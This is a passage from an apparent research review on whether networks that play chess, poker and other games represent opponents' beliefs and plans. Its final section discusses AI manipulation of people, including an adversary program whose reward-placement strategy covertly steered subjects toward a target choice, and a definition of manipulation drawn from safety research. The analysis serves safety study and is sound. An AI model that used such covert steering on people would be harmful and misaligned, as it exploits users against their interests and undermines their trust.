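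Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. Its early layers process the board before the rating enters the network, so their output is the same for every player. The two transformer blocks then add to this output without replacing it. Simple facts about the board should therefore survive unless the blocks learn to cancel them, and training does little to encourage this. The finding shows that Maia-2 does not imitate a novice by deleting information about the threat, but it would be stronger evidence in a network where the rating affected every stage of processing.

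### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues then tested the use hypothesis by trying to get strong moves out of the low-rating activations. Maia-2's last layer turns its final activations z into a score for each move. They left the rest of the network frozen and retrained only this layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters:

scores = Wz + b

They trained a separate version for each of the 71 facts with enough suitable positions. The target was always the move Maia-2 itself predicts at the highest rating. They also tried a gentler intervention with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. They multiplied the strength of the features that best indicated each fact by between 2 and 20. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

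The percentages below show how often the top-ranked move was the best one, on positions held back from training.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
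| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The "unchanged" column rises steeply partly because of the choice of positions. Maia-2 gets all of them wrong at its lowest rating level and all of them right at its highest. The first row combines the lowest level with the 1100–1199 level, so its 14.4% must come entirely from the 1100–1199 level.

Retraining removed most of the difference between ratings. At ratings where the unchanged network chose the wrong move, it failed to deal with the relevant fact 93.7% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the retrained versions. The improvement did not require training on low-rating activations. When Jiao and colleagues trained the last layer only on activations from the highest rating and applied it to the lowest band, it chose the best move 80.0% of the time.

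They argue that the better moves were already available in the low-rating activations, since a linear layer can only reweight what it receives. That premise is not quite true, because they also retrained b, which adds a fixed bonus to each move whatever the position. In the version trained on attacks against g4, every training position has a piece in danger on g4, and the right move either moves that piece or defends it. Retraining could therefore save the piece without using any information about the threat, by adding a bonus to all moves that start from g4 and leaving the original scores to decide where the piece should go.

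A fixed bonus would carry over from high ratings to low ones. It could also explain another of Jiao and colleagues' results. In every rating band except the lowest, a layer trained on one fact did worse on average than the unchanged network on positions about other facts. They take this as evidence that each layer had learned to use one kind of knowledge, which is also possible. Testing the g4 layer on positions where the piece on g4 is safe would help separate the two explanations. A layer that responds to the threat should leave the piece alone, while one that has learned a bonus would keep moving it.

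Amplifying features is less open to this objection because multiplying an inactive feature by 20 has no effect. Amplification recovered less, but 42.7% is far above the 16.3% for random features, and the accuracy of the original probes changed by less than one percentage point. Strengthening existing information about the threat therefore leads to better moves, as the use hypothesis predicts.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that when an AI system performs poorly under one set of test conditions, the result can understate what it could do with the information it holds. Similarly, a simulated student that makes a beginner's mistakes may still contain an expert's knowledge. They have shown this only for Maia-2 and do not claim that language models told to act like novices work the same way.

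### What skill changes inside the network

Maia-2's original last layer is the same for every rating and does not receive the rating as a separate input, so it can produce different moves at different ratings only if the activations reaching it differ. The change from strong to weak play therefore happens earlier, in the two transformer blocks. Retraining the last layer can compensate for that change but can't show how the change happens, as Jiao and colleagues acknowledge.

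Other probe studies have found that some information does get weaker at low ratings. When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, they trained probes to read Stockfish's evaluation of the position, a number for who is winning and by how much. These probes did better as the rating rose. At every rating, they also did worse after the layers that account for skill than before them. Probes for whether the player could capture the queen showed no such trend, which agrees with the later study. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* also reports that many chess concepts are easier to read from networks that imitate stronger players.

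The findings are compatible if the type of information matters. Looking along a diagonal is enough to check whether a bishop attacks a queen, but who is winning depends on what happens next. The encoding hypothesis may be right for judgments that depend on future play and wrong for facts visible in the current position.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the network may be adjusting for the imperfections of human players. That would be very relevant to blind spots, because the network might be replacing the true evaluation with a weak player's. But Maia-2 also learns to predict the result of the game. A small advantage decides fewer games between weak players, so an exact evaluation is less useful for predicting results at low ratings. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what real players thought of the positions. If the activations encode the player's opinion,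 a probe should predict that opinion, including its errors.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, traced the effect of the rating through a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3. The network has eight layers with 16 attention heads each, which are units that pass information between squares. Litman removed one head at a time, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the computation behind that move is then:

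depth = Σ (layer × change in score) / Σ (change in score)

Suppose that removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6 at every rating, while removing one in layer 5 changes it by 0.2 at a low rating and 1.2 at a high one. The average depth, weighted by these changes, rises from 2.75 at the low rating to 4.0 at the high one, although the head in layer 2 contributes the same amount at both.

Litman found a similar pattern in the real network. For knight forks that attack the king and queen together, the average depth of the computation increased by 0.88 layers between ratings of 700 and 2500. For the same fork by a pawn, bishop or rook, it increased by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. One head in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect across ratings. The effects of two deeper heads grew four- to eightfold, and by 2500 these two heads accounted for 30% of the total for knight forks. The computation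 behind blunders also became deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even as blunders became less likely, so the trend does not simply reflect growing confidence in good moves.

A higher rating therefore engages specialised parts of the network, rather than only changing how the last step weighs the results. Greater depth in this sense does not mean looking further ahead in the game, as puzzles with checkmate in one, two and three moves showed no clear difference. The study is also consistent with the steady probe accuracies, because removing a head measures how much its output affects the move, while a probe measures only whether information is present.

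Litman's earlier work shows that such parts can be misnamed. In a smaller Maia-3, removing one head sharply lowered the score of knight forks, and Litman at first called it a fork detector. But in *Fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, removing the same head barely affected pawn forks. The head supports knight moves that create real threats and suppresses pointless ones. The features that Jiao and colleagues amplified could also be misnamed, since they chose each one by how well its activity matched a rule. A feature that is active whenever the queen is in danger might instead represent "this piece should move".

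### Is a low weight a blind spot?

The evidence so far suggests that Maia-2 represents the attack on the queen, but that this representation has little effect on the predicted move when White is rated 1100.

The simpler reading is that the network has learned how strongly threats affect moves at each rating. Imagine a network that compares only the bishop move and the queen's retreat to g3. With no threat on the board, it scores the bishop move 2 points higher. A threat adds w points to the retreat, and w grows with the rating. The probability of the bishop move is then:

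P(bishop to c4) = 1 / (1 + e^(w − 2))

The calculation gives 60% for a player rated 1100 (w = 1.6) and 5% for a player rated 2000 (w = 5). It is a behavioural model because it has no term for what White has seen.

The alternative reading is that this weight is the network's representation of the blind spot. In the account at the beginning, the bishop move had a probability of 0.80 × m, where m is the chance that White has missed the attack. Setting the two formulas equal gives:

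m = 1.25 / (1 + e^(w − 2))

The chance of a miss is then 75% at a rating of 1100 and 6% at 2000. Anyone who knows w can calculate m, so records of moves cannot be evidence for one reading over the other. The same is true of the probability of plan A and the forecast of aggression.

The second reading has some support. The network represents the fact that the bishop attacks the queen, but predicts the move of someone on whom that fact has little effect. This is close to what attributing an oversight requires, and if the network predicts only moves, the attribution may have no further role. The effect of skill is also more specific than a difference in general carelessness would be. In Litman's experiments, it was larger for knight forks than for other forks. It was also larger for moves that uncover an attack, as Black's pawn move does, than for the best other move in the same position.

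But a threat gets a low weight whenever it has little influence on White's move, whatever the reason. White may not have seen the bishop, may think that something guards the queen, or may have seen the danger and decided that an attack on f7 is worth it. Only the first is a blind spot in the sense used here. Maia-2 would need to separate these cases for its weight to represent what White has overlooked.

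A more serious objection is that Maia-2 receives only the board and the two ratings, so its activations are the same whether or not White has noticed the black bishop. At most, the network could represent how often players of White's strength overlook such an attack, not whether White has overlooked this one.

### The three tests and the missing probe

Maia-2 passes only part of the separation test. Its information about the board stays accurate when it predicts a player who ignores that information, so imitating a novice does not corrupt the network's first-order beliefs. But all 172 labels describe the true position, not White's view of it. Tang and colleagues found that changing the rating of the player to move altered up to 22% of predicted moves, while changing the opponent's rating altered at most 6%, which is some evidence that the network treats the two players separately. Jiao and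 colleagues always gave both players the same rating, so they could not test whether the weight on a threat depends on the player who faces it.

The retrained layers could not have passed the shared-cause test, because each one changes only the scores for moves. Maia-2 forecasts the result through a separate output that reads the same frozen activations, so the forecast stays unchanged. Amplified features are more promising because they act before both outputs, though Jiao and colleagues looked only at their effect on moves. If amplifying a feature represents White noticing the attack, White should save the queen more often and the forecast for White should improve. If it represents a more severe attack on the queen, the forecast for White should probably get worse. This experiment can use the existing network, features and outputs.

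The probes transferred from one rating to another, but they decoded a fact about the board. Nobody has tested whether a variable for what a player overlooks transfers to new kinds of threat.

All three tests need a probe that predicts whether a given player will miss a given threat, and no published study has trained one. The network being probed must receive some input that differs between players of the same rating, which rules out Maia-2. Maia-3's input includes the recent positions, and the input to Dziwniel and Lu's network also includes the clock.

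The labels should come from the moves people played in real games. Jiao and colleagues already have a rule that checks whether a move deals with a threat, and researchers could apply it to those moves. A strong player may see a threat and ignore it to make a bigger one, so it would help to leave out positions where ignoring the threat is a good move by an engine's evaluation, and to ask some players afterwards what they had seen.

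The probe would also need a demanding baseline. The network's move probabilities already give the chance that the player will ignore the threat, as the total probability of all the moves that fail to deal with it. A probe that only recovers this total adds nothing to the network's prediction. Researchers should therefore compare players with the same total, say 60%, and check whether the probe's reading predicts anything else about them. A player who missed the attack should be more likely to leave the queen where it is on the following turn, and more surprised when Black takes it. A player who saw the attack and gambled should be quicker to rescue the queen if Black does not take it.

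Even a successful probe of this kind would at first cover only simple threats. Many human oversights involve a sequence of moves in which every piece looks safe until the second or third capture. Jiao and colleagues name multi-move planning as the next step for their method, and point out that rules applied to the current board cannot supply the labels for it. An engine could find the sequences, but only evidence from the players would show how far into each one they had looked.

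## Opponents' hidden cards, strategies and plans inside networks

Unlike chess, card games and bluffing games hide facts from the players, such as an opponent's card. A researcher who runs the game knows all these facts and can easily label data for a probe, and several studies have looked for them inside networks that play these games. But a network can represent an opponent's card or strategy without representing anything the opponent believes.

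### Language models in three games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined three open-weight language models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models read the rules and the record of play as text and replied with an action.

In the matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose between two actions, A and B, for many rounds. The model is given the payoffs and all past actions, but not the opponent's strategy, which is a fixed probability of choosing each action. The poker game is a larger version of Kuhn poker, in which three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them are told the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, is not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. Every player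 in the poker game and The Chameleon is a language model.

Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on each model's activations just before it chose an action, and also asked the models the same questions in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers about the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). The models' answers were more accurate only for the secret word. For that word, the researchers measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each word, instead of training a probe.

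A probe might make an inference itself rather than read out one the network has made, since the activations also contain the record of play. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw observations from the matrix games and compared it with the probes trained on Llama's activations. The predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, because that strategy is little more than a count of how often the opponent has chosen A. It stayed near chance on the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type.

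One of the study's sample prompts shows why the type is harder. A type 1 opponent plays A 28% of the time, and a type 2 opponent plays it 63% of the time. If the opponent has played A in six of ten rounds, the evidence favours type 2 by a factor of:

(0.63 / 0.28)⁶ × (0.37 / 0.72)⁴ ≈ 9

If the two types were equally likely at the start, type 2 is now 90% likely. In another game with different percentages, the same ten choices may make type 1 more likely. A linear predictor cannot adjust for this because it gives each past choice a fixed weight. The probe is also linear, so Llama must have made the adjustment before the probe read its activations.

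### When the inference takes more steps

Sobotka and colleagues then varied how many steps the model needs to infer the opponent's type. In the easiest setting, the prompt gives one strategy for each type, as above. In the next, each type has one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds. In the hardest, the types differ in their payoffs, so the model has to work out the equilibrium strategy for each set of payoffs and compare both strategies with the opponent's moves so far.

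Random guessing would be right half the time. Probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time in the first setting and less than 65% in the second. In the third, some results were close to chance. Accuracy fell in the same way with a more flexible probe, so how the models stored the information does not fully explain the decline.

The hardest setting is the closest to a mental-state model because it derives the opponent's behaviour from what the opponent wants. But some of the drop in accuracy may occur simply because the types can be harder to tell apart. In the sample prompt for this setting, the two equilibrium strategies play A about 50% and 70% of the time. After watching 15 rounds, an ideal observer would identify the type about 78% of the time, compared with 92% for the strategies in the earlier prompt.

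The models' actions followed a different pattern. Sobotka and colleagues measured how often each model chose the best response, the action that pays most against the opponent's true type. For this test, they stated the payoffs in all three settings. The rate fell from the first setting to the second, but in the third it rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3, higher than in the first. The larger models thus seemed to play best in the setting where the probes recovered the least information about the opponent's type. The researchers suggest that the models may have worked directly from the payoffs and past actions, without representing a type.

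If so, this would be an example of a system playing well with only a behavioural model. However, the rates in the hardest setting are difficult to interpret. In the sample prompt, one player's gain is the other's loss. When an opponent in such a game mixes its actions in the equilibrium proportions, the other player earns the same from either action. Against the type that plays A 70% of the time, the model's expected payoffs are:

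action A: 0.7 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 8.8 = 6.14

action B: 0.7 × 8.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 6.14

Both actions are best responses, so the high rates may partly reflect how the study scored ties.

### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models use the decoded information by changing it. In the matrix games, they added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations to push the model towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy. In about 70% of games, compared with 50% expected by chance, the model's choices moved towards those it makes when the opponent really has that strategy. In poker, they steered the models towards believing that the opponent held a higher card, but for gpt-oss this worked no better than chance. Steering towards a different secret word in The Chameleon also had no reliable effect, though it relied on the same crude readout that had done poorly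 as a probe.

The models also scored lower than their decoded beliefs would have allowed. In about 95% of matrix games, the best response to the decoded strategy would have scored higher than the model's own play. The researchers evaluated that play as a pair of probabilities, so the best response scores slightly higher even when the model gives the worse action only a 1% chance. The size of the loss is therefore more informative than how often it occurs. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have gained 96.2% of the rest. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they counted only each model's preferred action.

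They attribute the loss to a weak link between belief and action, but some of it may have little to do with beliefs about the opponent. The payoffs were random, and in half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In another of the sample prompts, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A has failed to compare the payoffs, and a better belief about the opponent would not help. Llama also favoured the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its decoded belief, but was much less consistent when the best response was B.

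Newer models do better in the simplest games. Sobotka and colleagues could not probe GPT-5.4 mini, so they compared its play with the beliefs it stated. Acting on those beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games where it had a third action.

### Beliefs about an opponent

All these results concern the network's own beliefs about the opponent. The opponent in the matrix games draws its actions at random with fixed probabilities, so it has no beliefs for the network to represent. An opponent in the poker game does have a view of its chances, but the probe reads only which card that opponent holds. The Chameleon comes closest to second-order belief, because the chameleon is the player who doesn't know the secret word. Even there, a network could identify the chameleon as the player whose clue fits worst, without representing that the player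 doesn't know the word.

The study therefore cannot pass the separation test, which needs labels for the opponent's view. The steering results show that the decoded strategy somewhat influences the model's next action, but the shared-cause test requires effects on several predictions about the opponent, such as what the opponent will do next. The researchers got similar results after renaming the actions and after presenting the matrix games as decisions by a company's chief executive. The transfer test is stricter than repeating the experiment in a new setting, because the original probe has to work there without retraining.

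The hidden facts also stay the same throughout a game, so they are more like traits than states. Even so, the models' beliefs about them tracked new evidence less closely as play went on. Sobotka and colleagues correlated changes in the decoded beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule requires, and the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. In the matrix games, Llama's later updates were also too small. A network would need to update more reliably to follow an opponent's changing beliefs and plans.

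### Networks trained on poker

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller network, with 87 million parameters, on over two million hands of six-player Texas hold'em. In this form of poker, each player has two private cards and can combine them with up to five shared cards. Computer programs played all the hands. Each program based its decisions on an estimate of its chance of winning and on randomly chosen habits, such as how often it bluffed.

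Although the title refers to beliefs, the probes did not test for opponents' hidden cards. One set read the rank of a hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. Linear probes were right about 80% of the time and two-layer probes about 98%, but the rank follows directly from cards listed in the input. Another probe estimated player one's chance of winning when the input hid everyone else's private cards. Its estimates correlated at 0.59 with values from simulations. These estimates are forecasts under uncertainty, but they could come largely from player one's own cards and the shared ones.

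Both kinds of information were clearest in the earliest layers. Kamel and colleagues report no interventions. They also report no results for an untrained network, so their two-layer probes may have computed much of the answer themselves. In an appendix, Kamel and colleagues argue that a good predictor of poker hands should maintain a belief about each opponent's cards, and that researchers should be able to read and edit it. This follows from the theory of belief states, but their experiments do not test it.

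*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a system that plays dou dizhu, a Chinese card game for three people. The system includes a separate network whose only task is to predict which opponent holds each unseen card. This gives the system a useful first-order belief, but because the belief was built in, the system cannot show whether a network trained only to predict moves would form one.

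### Look-ahead in Leela

Plans are harder to label than cards, but chess puzzles help because each one has a single best line of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used about 22,500 puzzles to test whether Leela represents future moves. They studied only the network that proposes moves, without the full engine's tree search.

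In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network could learn to pick such knight moves from their general appearance, or it could compute that the rook will reach h4. To test which it does, they used activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied its activations for one square into the run on the original position, and measured the change in the network's output.

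The square where the player's second move lands, h4 in this puzzle, was unusually important for choosing the first move. Patching it in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the square that differed between the two positions, no other square averaged even a third of this effect. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. A simple probe predicted where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

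The opponent's reply mattered much less. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding it doesn't make the first move look any worse. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) followed longer lines and found weak traces of the player's fourth move. Probes suggested that the network also encodes the opponent's replies, but patching the squares the opponent moved to had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. Cruz also found that in positions with two good lines, patching a square from one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it compares them.

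### Whose plan is it?

Leela's training suggests that it can predict an opponent's reply without attributing a plan to the opponent. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network learns to match the results of tree searches from games that Leela plays against itself. It therefore learns to predict strong replies, of the kind Leela would play from the other side of the board. The version that Jenner and colleagues and Cruz studied receives only the current position, so it must predict the same reply from a beginner as from a grandmaster. After White's bishop move in the running example, it would presumably predict that Black takes the queen, although some weak players would miss the chance.

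An agent that predicts another player by asking what it would do in their place can still attribute a goal to them. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that use their own policy to infer another player's hidden goal from that player's actions. Each agent keeps an estimate of the other player's goal, which can differ from its own goal. The studies of Leela have not found a similar variable for the opponent, so the opponent's expected reply is better described as part of the network's own search for a good move.

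The network can also represent a line of play and then not follow it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, since probes could read the later moves and intervening on those moves still changed the probability of the correct first move. When the researchers reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it chose the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. As with threats in Maia-2, finding a player's plan inside a network would therefore not show that the plan determines the predicted move.

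Look-ahead in Leela shows some transfer. Cruz found that the same attention head helps connect the first move with the second, third and fourth, depending on the pattern of squares involved. But the puzzles cannot provide a separation test, because they are labelled with the best line for both sides, not with either player's intentions.

Maia-3 would be a better subject for that test, since it predicts human moves and receives both players' ratings. Researchers could choose positions where weak players usually miss the best reply and change only the opponent's rating. If the network has a separate expectation for the opponent, the reply that a probe decodes from its activations should change. To look for the plan of the player to move, they could train a probe to predict the follow-up that the person played, and test it on positions where that follow-up was a mistake. If it succeeded, the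 probe would be decoding something other than the best line, though this could still be a forecast of moves, as in the two-plan example.

### Where a partner is heading

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) looked more directly for other agents' goals in a network's activations. Three agents moved around a flat space with three landmarks, and scored best when each covered a different landmark without collisions. Each agent could see the others' positions but had no memory of earlier steps. Once the agents were trained, the researchers used linear probes to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would end up covering.

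The probes were right 50% to 70% of the time on the first hidden layer, compared with 33% by chance. They did worse on the raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to read. Accuracy was above chance even at the first step of an episode.

Part of this could come from the agent's own goal. If the agents avoid each other, one heading for landmark 1 can rule it out for its partners, and a guess between the other two landmarks is right half the time. The rest could come from the layout, since a partner will often go to a landmark near its starting point. The labels also record where each agent finished, which may differ from where it was trying to go. A test that separates the two would need episodes in which two agents head for the same landmark and one gives way.

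Matiisen and colleagues also paired trained agents with two unfamiliar partners that always went straight to the same landmarks, leaving one for the trained agent. An agent from one training run had covered the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes with its usual partners. With the unfamiliar partners, it completed the task in 78% of episodes when that landmark was free, but in only 5% and 2% when one of the other two was free. The agent seems to have learned a fixed division of the landmarks that required little attention to its partners' actions.

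The main probe results came from other agents, so this failure does not show that the decoded goals fail to transfer. For those agents, the researchers shuffled the order of the partners in each training episode, which discouraged fixed roles, and the agents succeeded about as often with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones. Testing transfer would require running the original probes with the unfamiliar partners, which the study does not report. The study also includes no interventions, so it cannot show whether an agent uses the decoded goal to choose its own goal.

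### Beliefs about beliefs

Some games directly reward second-order beliefs. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Whether a hint helps depends on what its receiver already believes and how they will interpret it.

Several researchers have built this kind of reasoning into artificial players. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues trained agents with explicit models of what others believe, including what others believe about others' beliefs (*Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Agents with these higher-order models did better than agents with simpler ones. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) also proposes a way to represent nested beliefs. This work shows that second-order beliefs can be useful, but it is not evidence that networks develop them on their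 own, because the designers supplied the structure.

Other studies ask language models to state second-order beliefs in words. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) prompts a model to explain how a partner will understand its hint. *PolicyEvol-Agent* (2025) prompts a card-playing agent to estimate what its opponent believes about the agent's cards. *MafiaScope* (2026) questions agents during Mafia, a game in which some players have secret roles, and keeps the questions and answers out of the histories the agents use to act. The agents overestimated how often others suspected them.

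These answers may not reflect what the networks represent. In experiments by Sobotka and colleagues, the models' statements were usually less accurate than probes of their activations. A model may also state a second-order belief only because the prompt asks for one, and then choose its action without using that belief. *MafiaScope* reports both agreements and discrepancies between what agents said and how they voted. Searches found no studies that read second-order beliefs from a network's activations during Hanabi, poker or a social deduction game.

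Labelling an opponent's beliefs is one obstacle. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), which calls *MafiaScope* the closest earlier instrument to its own, points out that the hidden fact in such games is usually a role or a hand of cards that stays fixed. An opponent's belief is harder to label because it can change with every bet or remark. Artificial opponents, like the agents in the grid worlds of Rabinowitz and colleagues, would make labelling easier, because researchers can record what each one has seen and calculated.

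The programs that generated the poker hands for Kamel and colleagues would suit a first experiment, since each one estimates its own chance of winning. Suppose two players remain before any shared cards appear, and one holds two kings while the other holds two aces. A pair of kings beats a random hand about 82% of the time, but a pair of aces only about 18%. If a network receives both hands, a probe for the true odds of the kings winning should output about 18%, while a probe for what the player with the kings believes should output about 82%. An intervention that raises the second estimate should make the network predict more raises and fewer folds from that player, without changing its forecast of who will win if both stay in.

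Bluffing would be a harder case, because a bluff works by changing what the opponent believes about the bluffer's cards. To study it, researchers would need artificial opponents that revise their estimates of a player's cards when that player bets.

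## Experiments that steer people with a learned model of their choices

Several research groups have built programs that use models trained on earlier participants' choices to steer people in tasks much simpler than poker. Their experiments bear on how much a system has to represent about a person before it can manipulate them, a question that probes cannot answer.

### What counts as manipulation

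*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour comes from reasoning or planning towards an objective rather than from chance. Its influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The influence is harmful if the person would have been better off without it.

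Each axis is hard to measure, and Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition of manipulation, but they think covertness is probably necessary. A person who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, while one who knows about it but does not agree is being coerced. A usable definition of manipulation is therefore covert influence that a system exerts in pursuit of an objective, at the person's expense.

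Deception is narrower than manipulation, because it means causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. A person can manipulate someone without saying anything untrue. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane tells the friend about real plane crashes.

This definition doesn't require the manipulator to represent beliefs. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI system may use different concepts from people, so its planning might not look like an attempt to influence a mind even when it has that effect.

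### Two predictions

Suppose a manipulator is choosing an action a after a history h, and the person may respond with any of several choices c. If R is the manipulator's reward, the expected value of the action is:

value(a) = Σ P(c | a, h) · R(a, c)

A manipulator that plans several steps ahead repeats this calculation at each step. The only term that describes the person is P(c | a, h), which is a behavioural model. The first prediction is therefore that a behavioural model is enough to steer the person.

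However, the calculation is only as good as its probabilities. A shop's records might show that the phrase "only two left" increases sales, and a behavioural model can exploit this. Now a customer walks past the open storeroom and sees it full of the same product. If the records contain no such case, the behavioural model has little basis for predicting what the customer will do. A model in which the phrase works by making customers believe that stock is low would predict that the phrase will fail here and may make the customer suspicious. The second prediction is that manipulation in new situations needs a model of what the victim believes.

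### Should AI systems model people at all?

The two predictions matter for a dispute about how to build safe AI. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urge caution about designs for artificial general intelligence that use "human models". Their term covers models of what people value and models that imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour, so it would include a behavioural model such as Maia. They want researchers to put more effort into approaches that don't use human models, alongside those that do. The main safety argument is that a system that has learned very little about people is far from being able to trick them.

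Critics reply that avoiding human models would also rule out some useful safeguards. If people supervise a system's reasoning, the system is likely to learn about them, but the supervision might improve safety more than this knowledge reduces it. Another objection is that a system acting in the real world will probably have to model people anyway, while one that doesn't poses little danger.

The experiments suggest that, at least in simple tasks, a system can steer people using a simple predictor of their behaviour, without a detailed model of their beliefs. If so, designers who restrict only detailed models of beliefs would still allow some dangerous systems.

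### An adversary for a two-choice task

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports the founding experiment. Subjects chose between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, a program called the adversary set whether each side would pay. It was designed to make the subject choose one side, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the session.

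Training the adversary on people would have taken far too many sessions, so Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a "learner model" to stand in for them, using a method from *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019). The learner model is a recurrent network that updates an internal state after each choice and its outcome, and uses that state to predict the next choice. They fitted it to the choices of 484 people who had done the same task without an adversary. They then froze its weights and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the adversary whenever the model chose the target.

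Finally, Dezfouli and colleagues tested the adversary on 157 new people. The learner model only received each subject's choices and rewards, and the adversary used the model's resulting internal state to decide where to put the next rewards. Subjects chose the target on 70% of trials, although both sides carried the same number of rewards. Against the learner model, the adversary had reached 76.4%. They suggest that the two groups of subjects may have differed. The adversary may also have learned to exploit errors in the learner model that people do not share.

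In simulations, the adversary began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the learner model predicted that the subject would stay there, the adversary placed rewards on the other side, where the subject was unlikely to find them. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later, but briefly rewarded it more often if the subject chose the other side. Some simulated subjects tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other side, so the adversary placed the other side's rewards on the trial just after such a try.

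Some invented numbers show why this is so effective. Say the adversary places all 25 target rewards on trials where the subject has a 90% chance of choosing the target, and all 25 of the others on trials where the subject has a 10% chance of choosing the other side. On average the subject will collect:

from the target: 25 × 0.90 = 22.5 rewards

from the other side: 25 × 0.10 = 2.5 rewards

The subject sees nine times as many rewards on the target, and may reasonably conclude that it is the better side.

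### What the predictor's internal state contains

The learner model was designed as a behavioural model and trained only on choices and outcomes. But the adversary received the model's internal state as well as its forecast of the next choice, and that state may contain something close to the subject's opinion of the two sides.

Artificial subjects make this easier to see. Dezfouli and colleagues also tested their method on programs that follow Q-learning, a standard model of how people learn from reward. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q of what each side pays. After choosing a side and receiving a reward r (1 or 0), it updates the estimate for that side:

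Q′ = Q + α(r − Q)

Here α is the speed of learning. The learner then chooses the side with the higher estimate more often, and this preference grows with the gap between the estimates.

Two such learners, both with α = 0.5, might value the sides differently, one valuing the left at 0.8 and the right at 0.6, and the other valuing them at 0.3 and 0.1. The gap is 0.2 for both, so they are equally likely to choose left next. If both choose left and receive a reward, the first learner's estimate for the left rises to 0.90 and its gap to 0.30, while the second learner's estimate rises to 0.65 and its gap to 0.55. The second learner now has a much stronger preference for the left than the first.

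The learner model has to retain more than the probability of a subject's next choice to forecast later ones, as the theory of predictive states implies. An adversary that uses this information could be acting on something like the subject's false estimate that the target gives more reward, or equally well on a set of tendencies, such as "likely to stay after one more reward". As with the two-plan player, the subject's choices do not determine which description is right.

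The task would suit a separation test, because the researchers know how many rewards each side carries. Dezfouli and colleagues measured only choices, but researchers could also ask subjects during the session how often they think each side gives a reward, then train a probe to predict the answers from the learner model's internal state. A simpler experiment would train a second adversary that receives the forecast of the next choice but not the internal state. If it steered subjects just as well, the extra information about the subject in the internal state would not matter for this kind of manipulation.

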